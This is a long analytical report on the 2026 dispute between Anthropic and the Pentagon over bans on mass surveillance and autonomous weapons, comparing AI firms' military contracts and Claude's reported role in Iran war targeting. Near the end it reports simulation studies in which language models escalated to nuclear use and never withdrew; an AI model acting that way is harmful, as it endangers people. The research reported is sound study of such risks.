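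These instructions take up two sentences of a six-page document that is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive, not a statute. Hegseth did not say that the board could waive them, but he listed testing and evaluation among the obstacles to eliminate.

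In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Journalists took this as a reference to the talks with Anthropic.

President Trump went further on June 5 with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, for the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it orders the termination "for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Read literally, the order threatens any clause that restricts use more than the law does, including those the Pentagon had already signed.

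### Anthropic's negotiation with the Pentagon

The Pentagon made this demand of Anthropic before the January memorandum. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept all lawful uses instead. Michael, who had recently taken over the department's AI work, later said on the Ruthless podcast that he had read the existing contracts and found "25 pages of restrictions", including a ban on battlefield management. The blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) includes a transcript. Michael blamed the Biden administration for the restrictions, although the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, six months into Trump's term.

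The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The court did not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up. If only two remained, the ban on battlefield management must have been among those dropped, even though it is still in Anthropic's public policy. Amodei defended the two prohibitions by arguing that Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

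The two sides then argued about what would happen in an emergency. In early December, probably at the December 4 meeting where Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions by phone, he asked the company's leaders about hypothetical attacks. In the first, by his account, a swarm of drones was approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and AI would tell the drones from decoys and aim a laser at them. He says Anthropic thought it could work something out. The second was a Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States had two minutes to shoot down from space, and Michael says the answer was "call me".

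Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and said that Amodei's answer had outraged Michael. The two sides gave very different accounts of the exchange, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael acknowledges that Anthropic denied his version but says 20 people in the room heard the answer.

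The practical objection is sound, whoever is right about the words. Nobody could get a contract exception approved by phone in two minutes, and an officer who feared breaking the contract might hesitate. But the contract could have included an exception for missile defense in advance, and Anthropic seems to have tried something similar. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes an email in which Michael rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, writing that none existed "in our world". He had a point, because the same software might aim at a missile or a crewed aircraft. But rejecting the distinction also meant rejecting a missile defense exception, which was the easiest answer to his own example.

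Michael also had a broader objection. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said, according to Pirate Wires. That is a strong argument against 25 pages of restrictions but a weaker one against two restrictions, because any use outside those two would have needed no exception.

Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* that the talks stalled over the holidays, partly because Amodei fell ill. On January 14, Michael wrote to ask about Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei replied the next day, defending his proposed guardrails in detail. He said they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance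 to align on core principles".

Financial disclosures show that Michael held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, along with other AI investments. These holdings are a fair reason to read his account with some care, but they probably don't explain the Pentagon's position, since Hegseth had made the same written demand of every AI supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He called their concerns "understandable", but said the department's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. (Michael later recalled the deadline as a week.) If the company refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

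Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Anthropic said it would prefer to keep serving the department with its "two requested safeguards in place", but would help the department move to another supplier if necessary and keep its models available in the meantime. The next day, Trump and Hegseth ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) maintained that the company supported all lawful national-security uses of AI apart from the two exceptions.

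It is unclear how far apart the two sides were by then. In one late email, Amodei complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines" and pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance. His internal memo of February 27 describes a much narrower gap. According to an excerpt in techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, he wrote that near the end of the talks the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this "very suspicious" because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. The email and the memo may refer to different drafts, but if the memo is accurate, the last obstacle was surveillance rather than weapons.

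The negotiation continued after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. He apparently attached new contract language, but the court did not quote it, so it is unclear which side had changed its position.

The Information published Amodei's memo the same day. The leak can't have helped the talks, but the court record does not establish that it ended them. In the podcast interview, Michael claimed that Anthropic pulled out on the Thursday before the deadline while calling Trump a dictator. He was probably merging two events, since Amodei publicly refused on that Thursday and the memo, which mocked "dictator-style praise" of Trump, leaked six days later.

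### OpenAI's agreement and its March additions

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the clauses it considered relevant on February 28, and two more on March 2. It has not published the full contract, but it has disclosed far more of its terms than any other supplier on those networks.

The February text lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", with some limits. The first is that the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition weakens this limit considerably, because the contract doesn't require human control of a particular weapon unless a law, regulation or policy already does. The directive that OpenAI cites calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment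 over the use of force", and whether that amounts to human control is debatable.

The limits on surveillance had a similar problem. They required compliance with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, which the Pentagon had to obey anyway. They also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which implies that constrained monitoring was acceptable. A government lawyer could have approved the protest search under this text.

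The March additions are much stronger. Under them, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also agreed that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The protest search is deliberate tracking with purchased data, so the amended contract appears to forbid it, as Anthropic's ban would have.

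Government lawyers could still interpret parts of the ban narrowly. It begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which they might take to mean that it prohibits only what those laws already prohibit, although the sentence about purchased data makes this hard to argue. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are bigger loopholes. If an agency used ChatGPT to map a foreign agent's contacts and thousands of Americans turned up in the results, it could say that it had not set out to monitor them.

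The March text looks like the kind of limit Hegseth had told the department to avoid two months earlier, though the Pentagon may disagree. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. On that view, the clause only restates the law. Amodei thought the law allowed some of this surveillance. If he was right, OpenAI obtained a real restriction on a lawful use, one quite close to the phrase about bulk data that he says the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete a few days earlier.

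The Pentagon's promise that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service might matter even more in practice, because those agencies do much of the department's surveillance. But OpenAI says the department "affirmed" the promise, and the contract language OpenAI quotes does not include it.

OpenAI also claims that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen its limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined this claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and pointed to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Applicable law normally means whatever law applies at the time.

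The parties to a contract can agree to follow a document as it stood on a certain date. OpenAI's published text clearly does this only once, in a sentence about testing that cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, January 25, 2023. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clauses mention the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both many times.

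The testing rule may therefore be frozen, while the rule on human control probably changes whenever the Pentagon changes its policy. This could soon matter, because in June Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons shortly. If the new version required less human control, OpenAI could cite its public explanation of the contract, while the Pentagon could cite the contract's text. The March ban on domestic surveillance depends less on which version of a policy applies, because it describes the forbidden conduct directly.

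OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, so it might be able to block a use without first winning a legal argument.

### "Safety theater"

Amodei wrote his memo before OpenAI published any of these clauses. He called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it "just straight up lies". He also suggested that politics had decided the outcome, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI or its executives, had not donated to Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that he also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" in the memo and later apologized for it.

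OpenAI claimed nearly the opposite, that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said that other AI companies had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI combined a contract with safety software, cleared staff and cloud-only deployment. It also said it had three red lines where Anthropic had two, the third a ban on automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" systems. On this basis, it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

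OpenAI's criticism of its competitors has some basis. Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and relied only on a contract to enforce its two prohibitions. But those prohibitions were firm, whereas OpenAI's February clauses mostly repeated existing law. OpenAI's safety software can enforce only the rules the company chooses to build into it, and OpenAI might find it awkward to block something its contract allows.

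Amodei's charge is most convincing for autonomous weapons, because the contract defers to Pentagon policy and cloud-only deployment does not rule out weapons that stay connected to a data center. The charge is least convincing for surveillance, where OpenAI fixed much of the problem three days after Amodei wrote. Public criticism may well have pushed OpenAI to do so, which would mean the critics were right about the first version.

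### Google's agreement

Google's terms are known mainly from the press. OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that in mid-April Google was in advanced talks about using Gemini for classified work and was pressing for a ban on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Tom's Hardware reported that later that month Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to allow "any lawful government purpose".

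The amendment reportedly names two uses, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, for which the system "is not intended" and "should not be used". The same sentence ends with a qualification, that this concerns use without "appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek, citing The Information, adds that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

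If these reports are right, Google asked for a ban but got only a statement of intent. Contract lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, as OpenAI's March text does, while "should not" sounds more like advice. The phrase about human oversight might apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance is permissible if an officer supervises it. Even if a court treated the sentence as a promise, the clause on vetoes would make it hard for Google to act on a violation that the government considered lawful.

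Google's agreement differs most from OpenAI's in its duty to adjust filters. Google apparently has to help loosen its safety filters if the government asks, while OpenAI says it decides what its own safety software blocks. There may be good reasons for Google's duty, since filters designed for the public would block plenty of ordinary military work, but it removes a protection that could have made up for the agreement's weak wording.

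The evidence for Google's terms is thinner than for OpenAI's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes them to one anonymous source and reports that the full contract is classified. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* cites a Pentagon official who confirmed that the agreement contains the "lawful use" language. None of the reports mentions a clause that would keep current legal limits in force if the law changed.

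More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal, The Next Web reported. They argued that Google could avoid complicity only by rejecting all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Those words describe the reported contract fairly well. Google can still limit its involvement by turning down projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. But turning down a project affects only what Google itself builds, and the Pentagon could use Gemini for related work under the April terms.

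### xAI and the May agreements

xAI was the first of these companies to accept the standard for classified work. It reached an agreement by February 23, the day before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and may have been one of the suppliers he had in mind when he spoke of companies that had raised no concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that both xAI and OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", xAI for some classified settings too. xAI has published no clauses, and there are no reports that it asked for limits on surveillance or weapons.

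Even less is public about the eight agreements that the Pentagon announced on May 1. The announcement gave only the phrase "lawful operational use". In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a member of the Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

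Microsoft also signed one of the May agreements. It sells OpenAI's models under its own terms, so OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance may not bind a military command that buys from Microsoft.

The table compares the known terms, with Anthropic's two prohibitions for reference.

| Terms | What is public | Does the limit exceed the law? | Is it frozen to a date? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
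| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Descriptions in court records | Yes | No need, since they don't depend on the law | Anthropic, by contract only |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Selected clauses | Mostly not | Probably for weapons testing; doubtful for the rest | OpenAI, by termination or safety software |
| OpenAI, March 2 additions | Two clauses | Probably, on surveillance | Doubtful, but matters less | OpenAI, by the same means |
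| Google, April | Press reports; the Pentagon confirmed "lawful use" | In wording, but it may not bind | Nothing reported | Google has no veto |
| xAI, February | Reports that it accepted the standard | No limit reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Eight companies, May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and Michael said in March that he wanted to give all suppliers "the same exact terms", according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). The reported Google contract suggests that Google did not get the same terms. Google had asked for limits much like OpenAI's, but eight weeks after OpenAI won its ban on domestic surveillance, Google apparently accepted "should not" wording instead of a ban.

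## The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare

Anthropic refused to give up these two bans, but neither side has published the contract language behind them. The closest thing to an official text is a line from Anthropic's evidence, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei (2026) explained the bans at more length in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, but called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He considers both narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS Anthropic supported 98% to 99% of the military's uses.

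### Who counts, and how many

Neither wording defines "mass", and the two protect slightly different groups. A ban on surveillance of Americans covers a US citizen living in Paris but perhaps not a French student in Ohio. The reverse is true of a ban on domestic surveillance. American intelligence law mostly protects "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, so a contract that used this term would probably exclude the student.

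In Amodei's main example of mass surveillance, the government buys detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which it can do without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". On this reading, an agency could break the ban just by having Claude analyze data it already holds.

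### What surveillance law already forbids

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a warrant before it searches a home or taps a phone. For decades, courts held that people lose most of this protection for information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records and held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of them from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy such records.

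The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers spying inside the United States. To wiretap someone there for intelligence purposes, the government normally has to show a special court probable cause that the person is a foreign power's agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which allowed agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target, as long as the targets were abroad. Agencies may not target Americans this way, but they inevitably pick up messages from Americans who write to the targets, which officials call incidental collection.

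Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover, especially abroad. It lets agencies collect information about US persons only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend the order without Congress's approval. The Pentagon's 2016 procedures treat information as publicly available if the public can buy it.

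That definition matters because data brokers sell location records gathered from ordinary phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. It also said it had allowed staff to search the locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Five searches is not mass surveillance, but the agency's own approval process imposed that restraint, not a statute. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never passed it.

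The Pentagon says the ban is unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Wiretapping the public without court orders is illegal, but American law does not define "mass surveillance". An official who does not consider buying and analyzing commercial data surveillance could make the same statement in good faith. In that case, Parnell's assurance would not cover this use of commercial data, which is the practice that worries Amodei most.

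### Whether AI changes what the law allows

Amodei's premise that surveillance law was not written for AI is largely a point about labor. Legislators never had to forbid profiling people on a massive scale because it was too expensive to do. If an analyst needed a working day to turn one person's locations, browsing history and contacts into a profile, a million profiles would keep 4,000 analysts busy for a year, so no agency would attempt it, whatever the law allowed. A language model could do the same work in minutes per person, with many copies running at once. It could infer someone's home from where their phone is at night, find their name in property records, and read their public posts for political opinions.

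Language models can interpret messages, photographs and badly organized files without a programmer having to prepare the data, which older software couldn't do. But agencies were analyzing data in bulk long before these models existed. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, and ordinary software was enough to trace who had called whom. Congress ended that program in 2015, showing that it can rein in surveillance, but it acted two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program and more than a decade after it began.

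Anthropic also had a more technical worry, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This could happen if an agency gave Claude a vague instruction and access to its databases, and Claude kept following leads from one person to the next. The risk is real, but it would also arise in foreign intelligence work, which Anthropic permits, so it is a better argument for supervising Claude closely than for banning one kind of task.

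### Bought records, incidental collection and foreigners

The search for everyone who attended protests in three cities plainly violates the ban. A search for one person is harder to classify. Suppose an agency suspects an American engineer of passing secrets to China and asks Claude to trace her phone through bought records that cover millions of people. The ban probably allows this search, because only one person is under surveillance and Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence. If the agency then asks Claude to find everyone whose movements resemble hers, the ban probably applies, because Claude has to examine everyone in the records.

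Amodei says the Pentagon wanted to delete the phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Depending on the words around it, that phrase might have prohibited even the search for the engineer, so the Pentagon could have had a more innocent reason for objecting than the one Amodei suspected. A ban on analyzing bulk data is easier to apply than a ban on "mass" surveillance, but it also rules out more legitimate work.

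Incidental collection raises a similar problem. Claude may summarize a foreign official's intercepted messages even if an American journalist wrote some of them, since otherwise it could hardly do foreign intelligence work. But the same database contains messages from a great many Americans. Agencies have long searched it for particular Americans' names without a warrant, and in 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote. If an analyst asked Claude to read the entire database and list every American who had criticized a war, the result would be mass surveillance in any ordinary sense, even though the government had collected each message lawfully.

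An analyst could also produce such a list by accident. OpenAI's ban would probably not cover this, because it applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance. The public descriptions of Anthropic's ban include no such condition, although the contract might.

Neither company's ban on mass surveillance covers foreigners abroad. Claude could compile a profile of every adult in a foreign city without violating Anthropic's ban, provided the work was lawful foreign intelligence. The Constitution does little for foreigners abroad either, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from an American search. Rosen noted in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that this lack of protection has long concerned American allies, who have worried about the reach of US intelligence since Snowden's disclosures.

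Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans protects American democracy more than it protects privacy. Distinguishing between Americans and foreigners is defensible because a government that watches its own citizens can punish critics and hold on to power, while it has much less control over people in other countries. But Amodei's point that scattered, harmless records can be combined into a complete picture of someone's life applies as much to Canadians as to Americans.

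### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and attacking targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. He also accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" one day, but argued that today's models are too unreliable to control them.

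No American statute or treaty specifically prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them as to any weapon, so commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and avoid attacks that would do civilians excessive harm. The main rules on autonomy are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon much as Amodei does, as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

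But the directive regulates these weapons instead of banning them, and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who understands the weapon, chooses the area and the type of target, and limits how long it can search for targets may have exercised enough judgment before launch. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that approval when military need is urgent.

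Parnell said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. This sounds close to Anthropic's position, but "involvement" could mean only launching the weapon. Anthropic's ban is stricter because it excludes Claude from weapons that the directive would allow after review. The ban would also still apply if the directive were rewritten.

### Missile defense

In Michael's examples, a drone swarm approaching a base and a hypersonic missile two minutes away, people might die if the military had to wait for human approval. The military has used automated defenses for decades. The Phalanx gun on Navy ships can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would often be too slow. The directive exempts such systems from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles, attack objects rather than people, and have a human supervisor.

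Whether Anthropic's ban covers anti-drone lasers depends on the wording. Shooting down an uncrewed drone kills nobody, so it is arguably not "lethal" autonomous warfare. But under Amodei's definition, a laser that selects and attacks drones with no human in the loop is a fully autonomous weapon, even if it only hits machines.

Michael's missile case, which allows two minutes to respond, is the easier of the two. If an officer sees Claude's recommendation and presses a button in that time, a human is still in the loop and the officer has no reason to phone anyone. The swarm is harder because nobody could approve hundreds of shots one at a time. Even so, a large language model in a distant data center would be an odd choice for aiming a laser when faster, specialized software exists. Anthropic's ban does not apply to other companies' software.

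Defensive systems can also kill the wrong people. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Michael told Amodei that he saw no real distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. These accidents give some support to his view, and they also support Amodei's concern about reliability.

### A drone that picks its own target

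Suppose an operator sends a drone to search ten square kilometers for enemy radars and destroy any it finds. If Claude chooses the radar and gives the order to fire, this breaks Anthropic's ban under either wording, at least if people are near the radar. Under the directive, the Pentagon could use the drone once it had passed testing and review.

If the operator picks a particular radar on a screen and the drone steers itself to it after losing its radio link, a human has selected the target. The directive classifies such a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. Amodei has praised the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which suggests that Anthropic would accept it.

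It is less clear whether the ban on autonomous warfare covers an engineer who uses Claude to write targeting code for a drone that won't run Claude. Anthropic's public usage policy prohibits this as weapons development, but the ban might not, because Amodei's stated concern is with models that "power" the weapon, and Claude would only be used before the drone takes off. The Pentagon could therefore get substantial help from Claude in developing autonomous weapons without using it to control them.

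### Target lists that a human approves in seconds

A human can also approve targets without really considering them. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. A human made the final decision each time, so this would not have been fully autonomous warfare as Amodei defines it.

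OpenAI's July 2026 principles are better on this point because they require human judgment to be meaningful in practice. Anthropic's public descriptions of its ban include no minimum time for a decision, no requirement to check the evidence, and no limit on how many targets one officer may approve. Rosen makes a related criticism of policy in general, arguing that systems that generate targets fall below the threshold for lethal autonomy even though they contribute directly to attacks.

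### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, kept using it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) explained that the military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, still described Anthropic products as in use in the Iran operations.

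Claude was used within Palantir's Maven. At a Palantir conference, Stanley described what Maven did in Iran, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarized the talk. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested the direction of attack and which munitions to use.

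According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as would have been possible before the system existed. That is roughly one every minute and a half. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported 13,000 targets struck by April 6, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list beforehand.

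Claude's share of this work is unclear. The Decoder wrote that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The military struck about that many, and it seems unlikely that commanders attacked everything Claude suggested and almost nothing else. Maven contains other AI tools, including image recognition, so Claude may have ranked targets or summarized intelligence about them without finding them itself.

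The military says that humans made the final decisions. If so, none of this broke Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why the military was using Claude to select targets after Anthropic's seemingly principled stand on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had objected to Claude deciding to fire, but not to Claude helping a person decide.

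### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation.

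In September, American officials gave the press the most detailed account of what caused the attack on the Iranian school. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database.

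Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, so some of the people approving targets apparently believed that the software was checking the data. Palantir, which made Maven, thought this was the military's job. Its spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and outdated data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*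 (2026). These accounts can all be true, because a system working from a bad database will recommend bad targets whether or not it includes a language model. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that using Claude in it would not have violated Anthropic's policies. Anthropic had established the principle that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it.

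The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether anyone had obeyed the principle without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is fair, though Amodei said only that he thought they had. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, also said only that he believed a human had made the final call. Amodei's narrower claim is correct under his own definition of the ban, which allowed Claude to help choose the target if a person approved the strike.

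This makes Minab a harder case for the ban than a clear violation would have been. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images. A person probably approved the target, but that didn't prevent the attack. A rule requiring someone to check recent images before an attack might have saved the school, but Anthropic had no such rule.

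The number of targets makes careless approval more likely. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked about such a campaign: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A model that compared every target with recent satellite images and public websites could well have found the school, but it would also give officers another reason to assume that the software had done the checking.

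### Are the models reliable enough?

Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare depends on its claim that Claude is not ready for it. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, summarized the Pentagon's answer that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. In its August order, the same court treated it as undisputed that language models can make skewed or mistaken judgments, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

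In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated conflicts. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though the models sometimes reduced the violence.

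Rivera and colleagues got similar results with older models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for two simulated weeks. All five models tested, including Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start. Neither experiment had human players, but in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many decisions, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly.

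These results are a good reason not to let a language model run a war, but they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's ban. The models made strategic choices in a game, and probably detected that it was one, whereas a drone's software has to distinguish a tank from a school bus. Developers have since released much stronger models, which might be more cautious or might just be better at winning.

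Figures on object recognition are more relevant. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Pentagon's figures are at least two years old and describe image-recognition software, not Claude, so they can't show how well a current model would do.

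They also show that human analysts make plenty of mistakes. If a model became clearly more accurate than the analysts, under realistic conditions and against an enemy trying to fool it, Amodei's main argument for the weapons ban would no longer hold. Even a very low error rate might be too high at the speed of the Iran campaign, since mistakes in 1% of 13,000 strikes would mean 130 wrong targets. The surveillance ban is different because a more capable Claude would make mass surveillance easier and more thorough, which strengthens Anthropic's objection.

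The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before use, so it may have better evidence than anyone else, but it has not published results for targeting. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

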